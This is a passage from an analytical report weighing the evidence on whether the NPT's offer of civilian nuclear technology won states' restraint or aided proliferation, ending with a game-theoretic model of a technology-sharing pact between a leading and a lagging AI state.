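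The range is sensible for testing whether the relationship matters. But all four countries eventually joined, unlike India, Pakistan and Israel, so the cases can show how an offer succeeds but not how often offers fail. Michal Onderco, one of the reviewers in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), adds that the book draws mostly on American archives and often lacks the views of the countries the United States was trying to persuade. American officials would tend to credit American diplomacy, so these archives may overstate its influence.

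### Whether it was an offer or a threat

Gibbons argues that coercion was rare. Nicholas Miller, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks her evidence suggests otherwise. The United States and Canada implied that Japan might lose its nuclear supplies, American pressure was central to Indonesia's decision, and Egypt faced threats. Miller also suspects that a personal appeal from an American president carries an implied threat, since the other government must wonder what happens if it refuses.

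Much of this disagreement depends on what a state already had. Canada was offering South Korea a reactor it did not yet have, so a refusal would have left South Korea no worse off. Italy and Japan already ran nuclear industries on imported fuel, which they stood to lose. The supplier's condition was nearly the same in each case, but the Italians and the Japanese had good reason to call it a threat. This difference would matter for AI because many lagging states already use the leaders' models. A leader that makes continued access depend on joining a restriction treaty is in the position Canada was in with Italy. That may work better than offering something new, since governments depend on what they already use, but it is also more likely to cause resentment like Egypt's.

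Sanctions are a broader threat, and they raise the same problem of evidence. Miller argues in a book of his own that they succeed mainly by deterring leaders from starting a weapons programme. A roundtable on that book from ISSF, an international security forum, accepts that this makes their success very hard to observe. Fear of sanctions and hope of technology would both have pushed a trading country towards the treaty, and the cases don't show how much each contributed.

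### Protection, reassurance and lack of interest

Alliances may explain much of the offer's apparent effect. Italy, Japan and South Korea all had American protection, so they could renounce nuclear weapons without facing nuclear-armed neighbours alone. South Korea's case suggests how much this protection mattered. Park began moving towards a bomb from 1970, as the United States was withdrawing from Vietnam and South-East Asia, and reactors could not have made up for the loss of an ally. The three cases cannot show whether fuel and reactors would have been enough for a state without such protection.

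States also wanted to know that others would keep the same promise. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues that how effective the treaty looked to states outside it explains changes in the pattern of membership over time better than American pressure does. That impression depended on how many states had joined, how strong the inspections were, how well members enforced the treaty and how far they had cooperated in the past. He illustrates the argument with the decisions of Australia and Switzerland and tests it on NPT membership data.

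Technology and reassurance that the treaty is working may together persuade states to join. O'Mahoney finds that stricter export rules made Japanese industry fear for its fuel, but also eased the worry in Japan that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were collapsing. If each new member makes the treaty look more effective, an offer that wins over one state may bring in others that never wanted the technology. A study of the recipients alone would not capture this effect. But if Kaplow is right, a leading state with a limited budget might gain more members by paying for good inspections than by giving away better tools.

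Finally, some states joined because they did not want nuclear weapons anyway. They could take the technology, avoid criticism and give up nothing they valued. These states were not necessarily the majority. According to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, most countries with peaceful nuclear programmes seriously considered military ones at some time, and the great majority of them dropped the idea well before they had a weapon. Many governments therefore evidently had something to renounce, but it is unclear whether the treaty influenced their decision to do so.

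### Whether membership itself restrains

The offer reduced defection only if it brought states into the treaty and membership then made them less likely to seek weapons. Case studies provide evidence mainly on whether the offer led states to join. Statistical studies have tried to measure the effect of membership, which is very difficult because governments choose whether to join.

Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join the treaty. The other 20 are interested and stay out, and ten of them start weapons programmes. Half of the non-members and none of the members have then sought weapons, even though the treaty did not change any state's decision. The real data would look much the same if membership had restrained nobody. Researchers call this a selection problem, and they cannot solve it by asking governments what they wanted, because a government that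 wants a bomb has good reason to deny it.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the best-known attempt to address the problem, a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They used states' observable characteristics to estimate how likely each state was to ratify the treaty, then paired members with non-members that looked similar in a given year. After this matching, the estimated chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

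Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can observe. If two states look alike on paper but one secretly wants a bomb and stays out of the treaty for that reason, researchers using matching will attribute the other's restraint to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result, though smaller ones could still exaggerate the effect. The data are also uncertain because governments conceal when weapons programmes begin and end. Few states have built weapons, so recoding a handful of cases can change a finding. Fuhrmann and Lupu tabulated 13 quantitative studies, of which six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Miller's remark in the roundtable that "quantitative study after quantitative study" shows the treaty helped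 is therefore too confident, although the most careful study did find that it helped.

Even a reliable estimate for membership would not be an estimate for the technology offer. As a first approximation, the fall in defection that is due to the offer equals

(rise in the chance of joining because of the offer) × (fall in the chance of seeking weapons because of membership)

On Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, membership lowers the yearly chance of seeking weapons by about 5.5 percentage points. Nobody has estimated how much the offer raised the chance of joining. If it was 20 percentage points, which is a guess, the offer lowered the yearly chance of seeking weapons by 0.20 × 5.5, or 1.1 points. If half of the apparent effect of membership is due to selection, the reduction is about 0.55 points. This calculation also assumes that membership affected states that joined for the technology as much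 as it affected other members. States that sign mainly for a reward may be less committed, as South Korea was for its first twenty months.

### Whether the benefits hold a state that wants to leave

A new government may regret its predecessor's promise. The NPT lets members withdraw, yet CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts only one withdrawal in the treaty's first fifty years, by North Korea. It adds that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

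So few states have left probably more because leaving is dangerous than because they fear losing technology. A government that gives notice and expels the inspectors all but announces that it wants a bomb, long before it has one to defend itself with. It can then expect sanctions or even an attack. The threat of losing technology matters less because much of it cannot be taken back. A supplier can stop delivering fuel, as the Italians feared, but the country keeps its reactor and its trained engineers.

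The offer clearly failed with North Korea. According to Gibbons, the country obtained supposedly peaceful technology as a member of the treaty, then left and used it in its weapons programme. Once it had the technology, it had little reason to stay. Gibbons therefore wants governments to agree on stronger responses to states that abuse the right to withdraw, which would do more to deter another such withdrawal than offering more equipment.

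A state can also defy the bargain without leaving the treaty, as Iran did when it breached its safeguards obligations. The treaty allows members to enrich uranium under inspection, so a government that wants the option of a bomb can come quite close to one without giving notice of withdrawal. Iran's membership did affect how other states reacted. Gibbons argues that President Obama could rally so many countries behind sanctions partly because they agreed that Iran was acting illegitimately, and not only because of American power.

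A separate agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, replaced those sanctions for a time. Gibbons, writing in 2021 after American actions had helped to undo the agreement, warned that future proliferators would not trust such deals to last. A benefit can keep a state in a treaty only while its leaders expect the supplier to continue providing it. Gibbons also noted that leaders in Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, all NPT members, had recently hinted at leaving the treaty or building nuclear weapons.

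The benefit can also lose its value. Gibbons believes that Article IV has probably been one of many reasons for states to stay, but she expects it to count for less in developing countries that lose interest in nuclear power because of its cost, its waste or public opinion. Some of these states are also angry that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. She thinks a mass withdrawal in protest is unlikely. If one came, many of those leaving could renew their promise not to build weapons through regional nuclear-free zones or the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons. A state may therefore leave a treaty and still keep to its purpose, whereas South Korea defected while it was still a member.

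### Why buying out a programme works only early

The NPT leaves its members free to develop enrichment and reprocessing, and the United States has tried to close this gap country by country. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) reports that the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed to give up both technologies in their nuclear cooperation agreements with Washington, but that Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were hard to convince. Refusing to sell nuclear technology is less effective than it used to be, because the American nuclear industry has shrunk and other suppliers offer easier terms, and punishing allies has serious drawbacks.

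Volpe therefore proposes to buy these programmes out with packages of political, economic and military help. He argues that this is likely to work only at the earliest stage, before a country has built anything that would be difficult or expensive to give up. A state with a working enrichment plant would have to give up the plant and the money and expertise it has put into it, rather than just the option of building one. Volpe sees little hope of buying out mature programmes such as those of Japan and South Korea, and more hope for Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

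Rewarding states early creates a different problem, which Volpe acknowledges is a high risk of moral hazard. If states learn that showing an interest in enrichment earns a reward, some will show an interest to get the reward. Developing countries also object to any legally binding promise to give up a right that Article IV protects. According to *Atoms for Asean* (Susanto, 2026), an analysis of nuclear plans in South-East Asia, Indonesia and Vietnam still want their own enrichment and reprocessing programmes, and China, Russia and the United States are competing to supply the region. Indonesia joined the NPT decades ago, partly to get technology, according to Gibbons, but that bargain did not settle the question of the most sensitive technology.

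If Volpe is right, the leader in an AI bargain has its own reason to settle early, because a middle power that is only planning a large AI cluster should accept a smaller offer than one that has already built it and hired the people to run it. At the planning stage, however, the leader cannot easily tell which governments would have gone ahead, and it may make concessions to several that would not have.

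### Which states the offer moved

The offer seems to have had most effect on industrialised countries with large plans for nuclear power, a dependence on foreign fuel and a government divided over the treaty, such as Italy and Japan. Both were also serious candidates to build a bomb, so the offer's effect was not limited to states that could never have built one. American officials singled them out in 1974 because they were close to a decision on the treaty, so a fairly modest push may have been enough. Both could also rely on an ally for their defence.

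Access to nuclear technology gave poorer states such as Indonesia a reason to ratify the treaty, but by then they had little remaining interest in building weapons. South Korea did want weapons, and still wanted them after it signed. Cuba appears to have joined out of fear. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea took the technology it could use and then withdrew.

This is encouraging if the lagging states are allies that already depend on the leading AI state's models and chips. A close rival, which has its own industry and no protector, is not like Italy or Japan, and the nuclear record has no clear case of such a state giving up a weapon in return for civilian technology.

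## Whether nuclear assistance helped states towards weapons

The offer of nuclear technology probably brought some states into the NPT, but the technology may also have made bombs easier to build. Political scientists have argued about this in earnest since 2009, when two statistical studies found that foreign help leads to nuclear weapons but disagreed about which kind of help. Later researchers have challenged both.

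The studies measure different effects. Some test whether aid makes a state more likely to start a weapons programme, which roughly corresponds to defection (d in the test set out earlier). Others test whether aid makes a state that has a programme more likely to succeed (s), or whether it makes a state more likely to end up with a bomb, which combines d and s. The difference matters because a supplier can tolerate some rise in s if the offer lowers d by enough, but if aid also raises d, nothing offsets the added danger.

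### How aid can help a weapons programme

Foreign nuclear assistance can help a state towards a bomb by providing equipment and materials, hands-on skill, or contacts. Materials matter because the hardest step is getting enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), one of the two studies that began the debate, reports that the IAEA assumes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a basic device. Yet *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) notes that suppliers exported sizeable quantities of weapons-grade uranium in the 1950s and 1960s as fuel for research reactors.

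Nuclear equipment is of little use to a state without people who can run it. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a metal cylinder at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to stop the cylinders from crashing. Iraq tried centrifuges and several other methods without success between 1981 and 1991. Pakistan had more help from China, which supplied it with enrichment technology in the early 1980s and had Chinese technicians stay until the plant was fully operational.

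Contacts help the people running a nuclear programme find expertise and suppliers. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch firm in the 1970s and went home with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. Khan's job was not foreign aid, but a fellowship or a joint project can create similar connections.

The IAEA's technical cooperation projects were much smaller than China's help to Pakistan, though some involved related work. The agency helped Pakistan prospect for uranium. In Syria it supported a pilot plant at Homs that recovered uranium from phosphoric acid, which is used mainly to make fertiliser. Inspectors later asked to see the plant while investigating a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. North Korea also received aid until June 1994, when the IAEA's Board suspended all but medical projects because the country was obstructing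 inspections.

It is harder to establish what these projects contributed to weapons work. Some claims rest on interviews with former IAEA inspectors rather than project records. A former inspector may well know what a project was really for, but an interview cannot establish how far the weapons programme would have got without it. The largest contributions to Pakistan and North Korea came from outside these projects. China gave Pakistan a bomb design, highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology, and Pakistan passed enrichment technology to North Korea from about 1997.

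### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb design

Kroenig's study covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and deals only with "sensitive assistance". A state received such assistance if another state helped it design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Reactors, scientific exchanges, uranium mining and fuel supply do not count. Kroenig required at least two sources for each transfer and found twelve recipients: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

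Of the states that received sensitive nuclear assistance, China, Israel and Pakistan had built a bomb by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The other eight recipients had none when Kroenig wrote. Six of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons by 2000 did so without such assistance. It was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, but it may still have made success more likely.

To estimate by how much, Kroenig used a hazard model, which treats the chance that a state without a bomb gets one in a given year as a baseline that the state's characteristics multiply up or down:

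yearly chance = baseline × exp(b1x1 + b2x2 + ...)

Each x is a characteristic, such as whether the state has ever received sensitive assistance (1 if it has, 0 if not), and each b is the estimated weight of that characteristic. The weight for sensitive assistance is 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, a recipient was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in any year as a non-recipient with similar income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and openness to trade. The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from a little over 2 times to about 28 times as likely.

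Kroenig also ran the model on only the 18 countries with active weapons programmes, and found that sensitive assistance multiplied their yearly chance of getting a bomb by about 4.4. This is the closest the literature comes to measuring how aid changes s. If this estimate is a fair guide, a supplier that gave such help in return for restraint would have to cut defection by more than three-quarters just to keep the overall risk from rising.

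The recipients already differed from other states. In about three-quarters of their years in the data after receiving help, they had a steel industry and a large electricity supply, compared with under a quarter for other states. They were also nearly three times as likely to have an enduring rival. Kroenig therefore repeated the analysis on 280 observations, matching recipients with similar non-recipients. The estimated effect grew to nearly thirteen times. As with the studies of NPT membership, matching cannot correct for a government's hidden wish for a bomb, which would also have led it to look hard for a supplier.

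The finding also depends on very few cases. It holds if one leaves out any one of China, Israel and Pakistan, but it loses statistical significance if one leaves out any two. Kroenig reasonably replies that this is unsurprising, since only one successful recipient would then remain. Still, a result that depends on three countries needs supporting evidence from their histories.

The histories of Israel and China support the claim that nuclear assistance helped states towards weapons. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble a weapon. The Soviet Union trained China's technicians and, between 1958 and 1960, gave it key parts for enrichment and reprocessing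 plants. China tested a bomb in 1964.

But these suppliers were not trying to limit their help to peaceful uses. Moscow lent China the parts partly because it feared an American attack on the mainland and wanted to strengthen China's defences. France supplied a weapon design, so it almost certainly knew that its help was for weapons. None of the three successful recipients belonged to the NPT when they received help, and two received it before the treaty existed. The cases show that a supplier can greatly speed up a weapons programme when it wants to, but they give much less evidence about what happens when a supplier tries to share only the harmless parts under inspection.

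Kroenig's cases are not always easy to classify either. He lists Egypt as a recipient because France helped it with reprocessing in 1980, but he also presents it as a state that never got a bomb because suppliers turned it down. He says Iraq and Taiwan received "little" sensitive assistance, but codes them the same as Israel in his model. This coding probably understates the effect of large transfers and overstates the effect of small ones.

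A state's own industry seems to have mattered more than foreign help. In the same model, a state that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 31 times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as one below that level. Withholding technology may therefore delay an industrial country without stopping it. Sharing technology may do little for a country that lacks the industry to use it.

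### Ordinary civilian cooperation

The second study, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), makes a much broader claim, that no nuclear assistance is free of proliferation risk. It examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of states between 1950 and 2000. States that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that most people regard as innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors.

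If this is right, a supplier in a bargain modelled on the NPT could not make its offer safe by withholding a short list of dangerous items. The offer would also be most dangerous when made to threatened states, which are the ones that most need a reason for restraint.

India is the best case for this view. In 1964, it opened its own plant to separate plutonium from the fuel of CIRUS, the Canadian research reactor that supplied the plutonium for its 1974 test (US-Korea Institute, 2011). Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance excludes research reactors, so India counts as a country that built the bomb without any. Yet without CIRUS, India would have needed another source of plutonium. Historians still argue about when India began a dedicated weapons programme, so it is unclear whether India sought a weapon because it had the reactor or used the reactor for a plan it already had.

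Counting agreements gives the same weight to one that leads to nothing as to one that delivers a reactor and years of training. States that sign many agreements also tend to be ambitious about nuclear technology, and some may have wanted a weapon from the start. In that case, agreements and weapons programmes would be correlated even if the agreements had no effect.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is an exchange about Fuhrmann's article in *International Security*, the journal that had published it, with responses from Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor. Fuhrmann and Kroenig agree that supply matters but differ on ordinary reactors. In a footnote to his 2009 article, Kroenig reported testing whether states that had received foreign help with a research or power reactor were more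 likely to get the bomb. They were less likely in every version of the model, and in some versions the difference was statistically significant.

Kroenig suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, since some states may have given up the chance of a bomb in return for reactors. The bargain's supporters hope for this effect, in which lower defection from the treaty outweighs any technical advantage towards a weapon. But suppliers may simply have preferred to sell reactors to states they trusted, which would have been less likely to build a bomb anyway, and the model's results are consistent with both explanations.

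According to Hymans, Philipp Bleek later ran similar hazard models and found no support for either Kroenig's result or Fuhrmann's. In some of his models, states that received civilian help were significantly less likely, in the statistical sense, to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that aid could have this effect and attributed the result to a factor missing from the models. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously. Careful researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from largely the same history. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in more than half a century, so small choices about dates, definitions and control variables can change the answer.

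### The IAEA's fuel-cycle projects

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation (TC), the aid most directly tied to the NPT's bargain. Their data cover 4,241 country-years (one country in one year) between 1972 and 2000. The outcome was whether a state began to pursue nuclear weapons, so this is a study of d. They expected some kinds of aid to make weapons programmes cheaper and therefore more tempting.

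One study separated the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation projects on the nuclear fuel cycle from its other projects. When the number of fuel-cycle projects rises from 0.7 to 4.1 and everything else stays the same, the predicted chance that a state starts a weapons programme in a given year rises from 0.14% to 0.75%. Other technical cooperation, including work in medicine and agriculture, shows no such rise.

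For most states the risk remains low even after this fivefold increase. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance over a decade would rise from about 1.4% to about 7.3%. But the effect is much larger for states that already have other reasons to want a bomb. For a state like Iran in 2000, the same increase in fuel-cycle projects adds 12 percentage points to the predicted chance. An average over all recipients would largely hide this effect, because most recipients are unlikely to seek weapons whatever aid they get.

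The estimates rest on only ten weapons programmes that began in the period, about one for every 424 country-years. If researchers misdated two or three of them, or missed a secret one, the estimates could change considerably. Having so few cases also weakens the finding that other aid is harmless, because a small effect would be hard to detect.

The other problem is that states may ask for fuel-cycle aid because they want weapons. The IAEA responds to proposals from governments, so the list of projects partly reflects what those governments are interested in. Brown and Kaplow addressed this by testing whether the start of a weapons programme is linked to the aid a state was receiving three years earlier. If the link holds across that gap, and the recorded starting dates are right, it cannot be due to states that started a programme and then applied for help with it.

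A state that received nuclear aid before starting a weapons programme may have sought the aid because it already wanted the option of a bomb. Suppose a government secretly decides in 1980 that it wants this option, obtains fuel-cycle projects in 1981 and begins work that outsiders can recognise as a weapons programme in 1984. The aid comes three years before the recorded start but a year after the decision. Aid and a later weapons programme may also share a cause. A government that wants to master the whole fuel cycle for prestige may be more likely both to request this aid and, later, to consider a weapon.

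The programme's small size also makes a purely causal explanation less plausible. In 2010, the IAEA spent under $7 million on fuel-cycle projects worldwide. A recipient's share of that sum seems unlikely to have cut the cost of a weapons programme enough to make the state five times as likely to start one. Some of the effect may be real, because a small project can teach skills worth far more than its budget, but a good part of the association probably reflects what the recipients already wanted.

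This should give supporters of a technology-sharing bargain little reassurance. If the aid caused weapons programmes, suppliers could prevent some by refusing it. If requests for aid are only a sign of interest in weapons, refusing them would achieve less, but suppliers could treat them as a warning. In either case, suppliers should look most closely at the states asking for the most sensitive help. Yet GAO found that the United States, the IAEA's largest donor, often saw little more than the titles of those states' projects.

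### Why power programmes have rarely led to bombs

In a 2017 article, Miller challenged the wider assumption that nuclear energy leads to nuclear weapons. He first sets out the usual case for it. An energy programme trains scientists and produces plutonium, which gives a state the means to build a bomb. It may also add a motive, either because the capability is tempting or because the programme creates an organisation that stands to gain from a weapons programme. France's nuclear programme began as a civilian one, which later supplied the military programme with expertise and some of its main advocates. Finally, an energy programme gives a government a respectable explanation for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology.

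Miller accepts that energy programmes make states technically more capable, but he finds that states with such programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed. In terms of the test, he finds no clear rise in either d or s. In an early outline of the research, in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, the data cover all country-years from 1945 to 2000, and a state counts as having an energy programme if a power reactor is operating or under construction. The preliminary results took account of alliances, security threats, type of government and industrial capacity. They also held when the analysis started in 1960 or 1970, by which time nuclear power had become economically practical.

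Miller's explanation is that energy programmes also create political obstacles to getting a bomb. One is that a secret weapons programme is easier to detect in a state with a civilian nuclear industry than in one without. A state that is building power stations buys regularly from foreign firms, which lets intelligence agencies collect information and even infiltrate the programme. Its reactors, research centres and scientists are obvious targets for surveillance, and inspectors usually have access to the relevant sites.

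The other obstacle is that a country that gets much of its electricity from imported fuel and technology has more to lose from sanctions, which worried the Italians and the Japanese in the 1970s. After India's nuclear test, decades of restrictions on nuclear trade significantly slowed its power programme and harmed other high-technology industries, as Weiss describes in *India and the NPT*. The restrictions did not make India give up its weapons, though, so sanctions probably work better as a deterrent than as a punishment.

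Miller's research outline also proposed a technical obstacle to building weapons. Suppliers that worry about proliferation often export light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. The plutonium these reactors produce can fuel a bomb but is not ideal, and getting better material would mean running the reactor in an unusual way that would arouse suspicion. The reactors also need enriched fuel, which most owners have to import. But Henry Sokolski, a long-standing critic of nuclear exports, calls them "nuclear bomb starter kits".

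Miller's results are compatible with Kroenig's, because an energy programme differs from sensitive assistance. A country can run nuclear power stations for decades without an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and Israel built a bomb without any nuclear power stations. Miller's results are harder to reconcile with Fuhrmann's, though the two measure different things, since an agreement may never produce a reactor and a power programme may need few agreements. The phrase "not significantly more likely" also does not rule out a moderate effect, because so few states have sought weapons that a study could miss one.

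Miller thinks civilian nuclear technology has seldom led to bombs partly because the fear that it would was a self-defeating prophecy. Governments worried that reactors would spread nuclear weapons, so they watched the recipients, insisted on inspections and threatened to cut off supplies, which helped to prevent that spread. He does not argue that the technology is harmless in itself, and a supplier that dropped these precautions because the historical risk was low would probably see the risk rise. Miller also calls the evidence for his two mechanisms preliminary, so it is less secure than the finding that nuclear energy and weapons have gone together less often than people expected.

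### How foreign ties can weaken a programme

Hymans argues that civilian aid may sometimes make a bomb less likely by weakening the recipient government's hold over its scientists. He criticises proliferation researchers for assuming that recipients gain whatever suppliers provide. Development economists in the 1950s similarly hoped that poor countries could absorb foreign science quickly, and were disappointed. Suppliers often cannot or do not pass on the practical knowledge that makes equipment useful. A weapons programme also needs talented people who will spend years on secret work that most of the world disapproves of.

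Foreign ties give scientists alternatives. Hymans borrows a framework from the economist Albert Hirschman, in which dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, complain, or stay loyal. A physicist who has trained abroad and has friends in foreign laboratories can find a job there. Even one who stays can argue with the government more freely, because it knows that a valuable employee might leave. Aid can therefore add to a country's equipment while making its best scientists harder to keep and command.

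Hymans uses Yugoslavia under Tito to test whether foreign aid reliably gives states the capacity to build a bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union and European states gave its nuclear programme very generous help at a time when suppliers imposed few controls. The programme still fell well short of its early goals and eventually collapsed. Its scientists used their international connections to challenge the leadership or to leave, and Hymans thinks the aid sped up the collapse.

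Yugoslavia is a demanding test because the aid was large and the controls were weak, but it is only one country, and big state projects fail for many reasons. Other programmes gained from foreign ties. Khan came home from the Netherlands and greatly advanced Pakistan's enrichment programme, and Israeli scientists who trained in France went back to work at home. Hymans himself says that aid advanced some states' weapons capacity and held back that of others. The effect probably depends on how far scientists support the government's aims, since those who believe their country needs a bomb are less likely to leave for foreign universities.

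### Which kinds of help carried the risk

The evidence that assistance helped states towards weapons is strongest for help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb design. Kroenig's estimates are imprecise but consistent with the detailed histories of China, Israel and Pakistan. Such help matters because it supplies the material and knowledge that are hardest for a weapons programme to produce. Nobody has found that the IAEA's projects in medicine and agriculture make weapons programmes more likely, and they offer a bomb maker little beyond general training.

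How dangerous a reactor is depends a good deal on what else the recipient has. India could make bomb material with a Canadian research reactor because it had its own separation plant and had no NPT obligation to accept inspection of all its facilities. A country with a light-water reactor, imported fuel and regular inspections is much further from a weapon. Fuhrmann's warning about ordinary cooperation is therefore most persuasive for threatened states with capable engineers and weak outside controls. Kroenig, Bleek, Montgomery and Miller found contrary results, so the warning has not held up well as a general claim.

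The IAEA's fuel-cycle projects are the hardest to judge. Brown and Kaplow found a large association with the pursuit of weapons, but it is doubtful that the projects caused most of it, because their budgets were small and would-be proliferators may have sought out the aid. A cautious supplier would still treat the projects as risky, because the predicted increase was concentrated among the states most likely to want a bomb.

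The nuclear cases suggest that a leading state should ask which step towards the forbidden system a recipient cannot yet manage by itself before choosing which AI tools to share. A tool that makes that step possible is dangerous even if it has a civilian purpose, as the CIRUS reactor did. The missing step will differ between lagging states, so a single list of safe tools would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

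## When a leader and a laggard both have reason to keep the bargain

No court could force a great power to keep sharing its technology or a rival to keep abstaining from research, so a technology-sharing bargain between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off. The nuclear record offers little evidence about when this is possible, because the NPT never closely tied what suppliers gave to what recipients did. Game theory can at least show what would be required. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, contains the model closest to this bargain.

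### How the game works

Two states, a leader and a laggard, each have a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in units. The gap is the leader's stock minus the laggard's. The game runs in periods of four steps each.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a probability ν of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It also has a probability φ of causing an accident or some other failure, and each failure costs both states λ.
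3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", the breakthrough that both want. If it is, the race ends. The winner gains τ in every later period and the loser pays κ.
4. If the race continues, the state that knows more may share some of its knowledge.

Knowledge is also useful before anyone wins. Each unit earns a state α per period if only that state has it, and α/2 if both do. A leader that shares a unit therefore loses half of what it was earning from it. Both states value a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ is a little below 1.

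Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it keeps the new one and shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, both states return to racing permanently. The threat is credible because, once cooperation ends, each state does best by racing if its rival races.

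### Why only a gap of two works

The paper's main example sets δ at 0.95, ν at 0.4, θ at 0.1, α at 0.9, τ at 1 and κ at 4. The expected cost of failures, λφ, is 0.25 per period for each state that does research. The paper plots only the differences between keeping and breaking the pact, but the totals below follow from its rules.

A shared unit earns the laggard 0.45 in every period from the next one on, which is worth 0.95 × 0.45 / 0.05 = 8.55 today. The leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods and shares the nine in ten that are not the breakthrough. The pact therefore brings the laggard 0.4 × 0.9 × 8.55, or about 3.1 per period. Its own research would bring 0.4 × 8.55, or about 3.4, but only 2.2 after subtracting the cost of the research and the losses from the failures it causes.

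Racing also gives the laggard a chance to win, which is about 35% from one unit behind, 24% from two and 17% from three. If it is defeated, it loses 4 per period forever, equivalent to a loss of 76 at the moment of defeat, while winning is worth only 19.

The pact lasts 25 periods on average, because the leader has a 4% chance of reaching the breakthrough in each one. For the laggard, its total value is

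(3.08 − 0.25 − 0.04 × 76) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.96) = −2.4

The three terms in the numerator are the shared knowledge, the leader's failures and the risk that the leader wins this period. The total is negative because the laggard is agreeing to lose eventually. The laggard accepts the bargain when racing would be even worse.

The leader decides after each discovery whether to share. Sharing costs it 8.55 at once, but keeps its rival out of the race.

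| Gap | Laggard keeps pact | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Who breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Laggard |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Neither |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader |

The pact holds only when the gap between leader and laggard is two. At a gap of one, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. At three, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself and accept a race. Even at two, the leader gains just 3% by keeping the pact, so a slightly more confident leader would break it.

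Lower stakes do not necessarily make a deal easier. If the harm from losing, κ, falls from 4 to 1, the laggard becomes willing to accept the pact at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share its technology in exchange for safety. Even at a gap of one, the leader gets 27.9 from withholding and 26.8 from sharing, so the pact fails.

Other values change the pattern. If useful knowledge is worth little (α below about 0.33 in this example), a laggard that is far enough behind gives up research without being offered anything. If failures do enough harm (an expected harm of about 0.45 in the example, up from 0.25), the leader has a reason to share however far ahead it is, because the laggard's accidents would hurt it too. If α is very high, no gap gives both sides a reason to keep the bargain, because the leader finds each discovery too valuable to share and the laggard finds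 research too valuable to give up.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many "units" separate the United States from China. The useful result is that as the gap grows, one side becomes more willing to deal and the other less, so both may agree only within a narrow range of gaps, or at none. Finke's estimate that China is about seven months behind does not show whether the current gap is in that range.

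### What happens when one side cannot see the other

So far, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also solve a version in which the laggard can do research in secret. Openly using its discoveries would expose it, and so would a failure. But it keeps receiving the leader's knowledge while it cheats, so it never falls further behind. For some parameter values, cheating is so attractive that the leader refuses to share in the first place. The pact survives if the breakthrough is likely to take many periods, or if failures are very likely or very harmful, because secret research is then not worthwhile for the laggard.

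Accidents are an unreliable way to catch cheating in AI, because a secret training run need not cause one that outsiders notice. According to the paper, some laggards would comply even with no chance of being caught, because they save the cost of research and receive the leader's knowledge anyway. That may be true of a state mainly interested in growth, but one that fears military subordination would probably consider the research well worth its cost.

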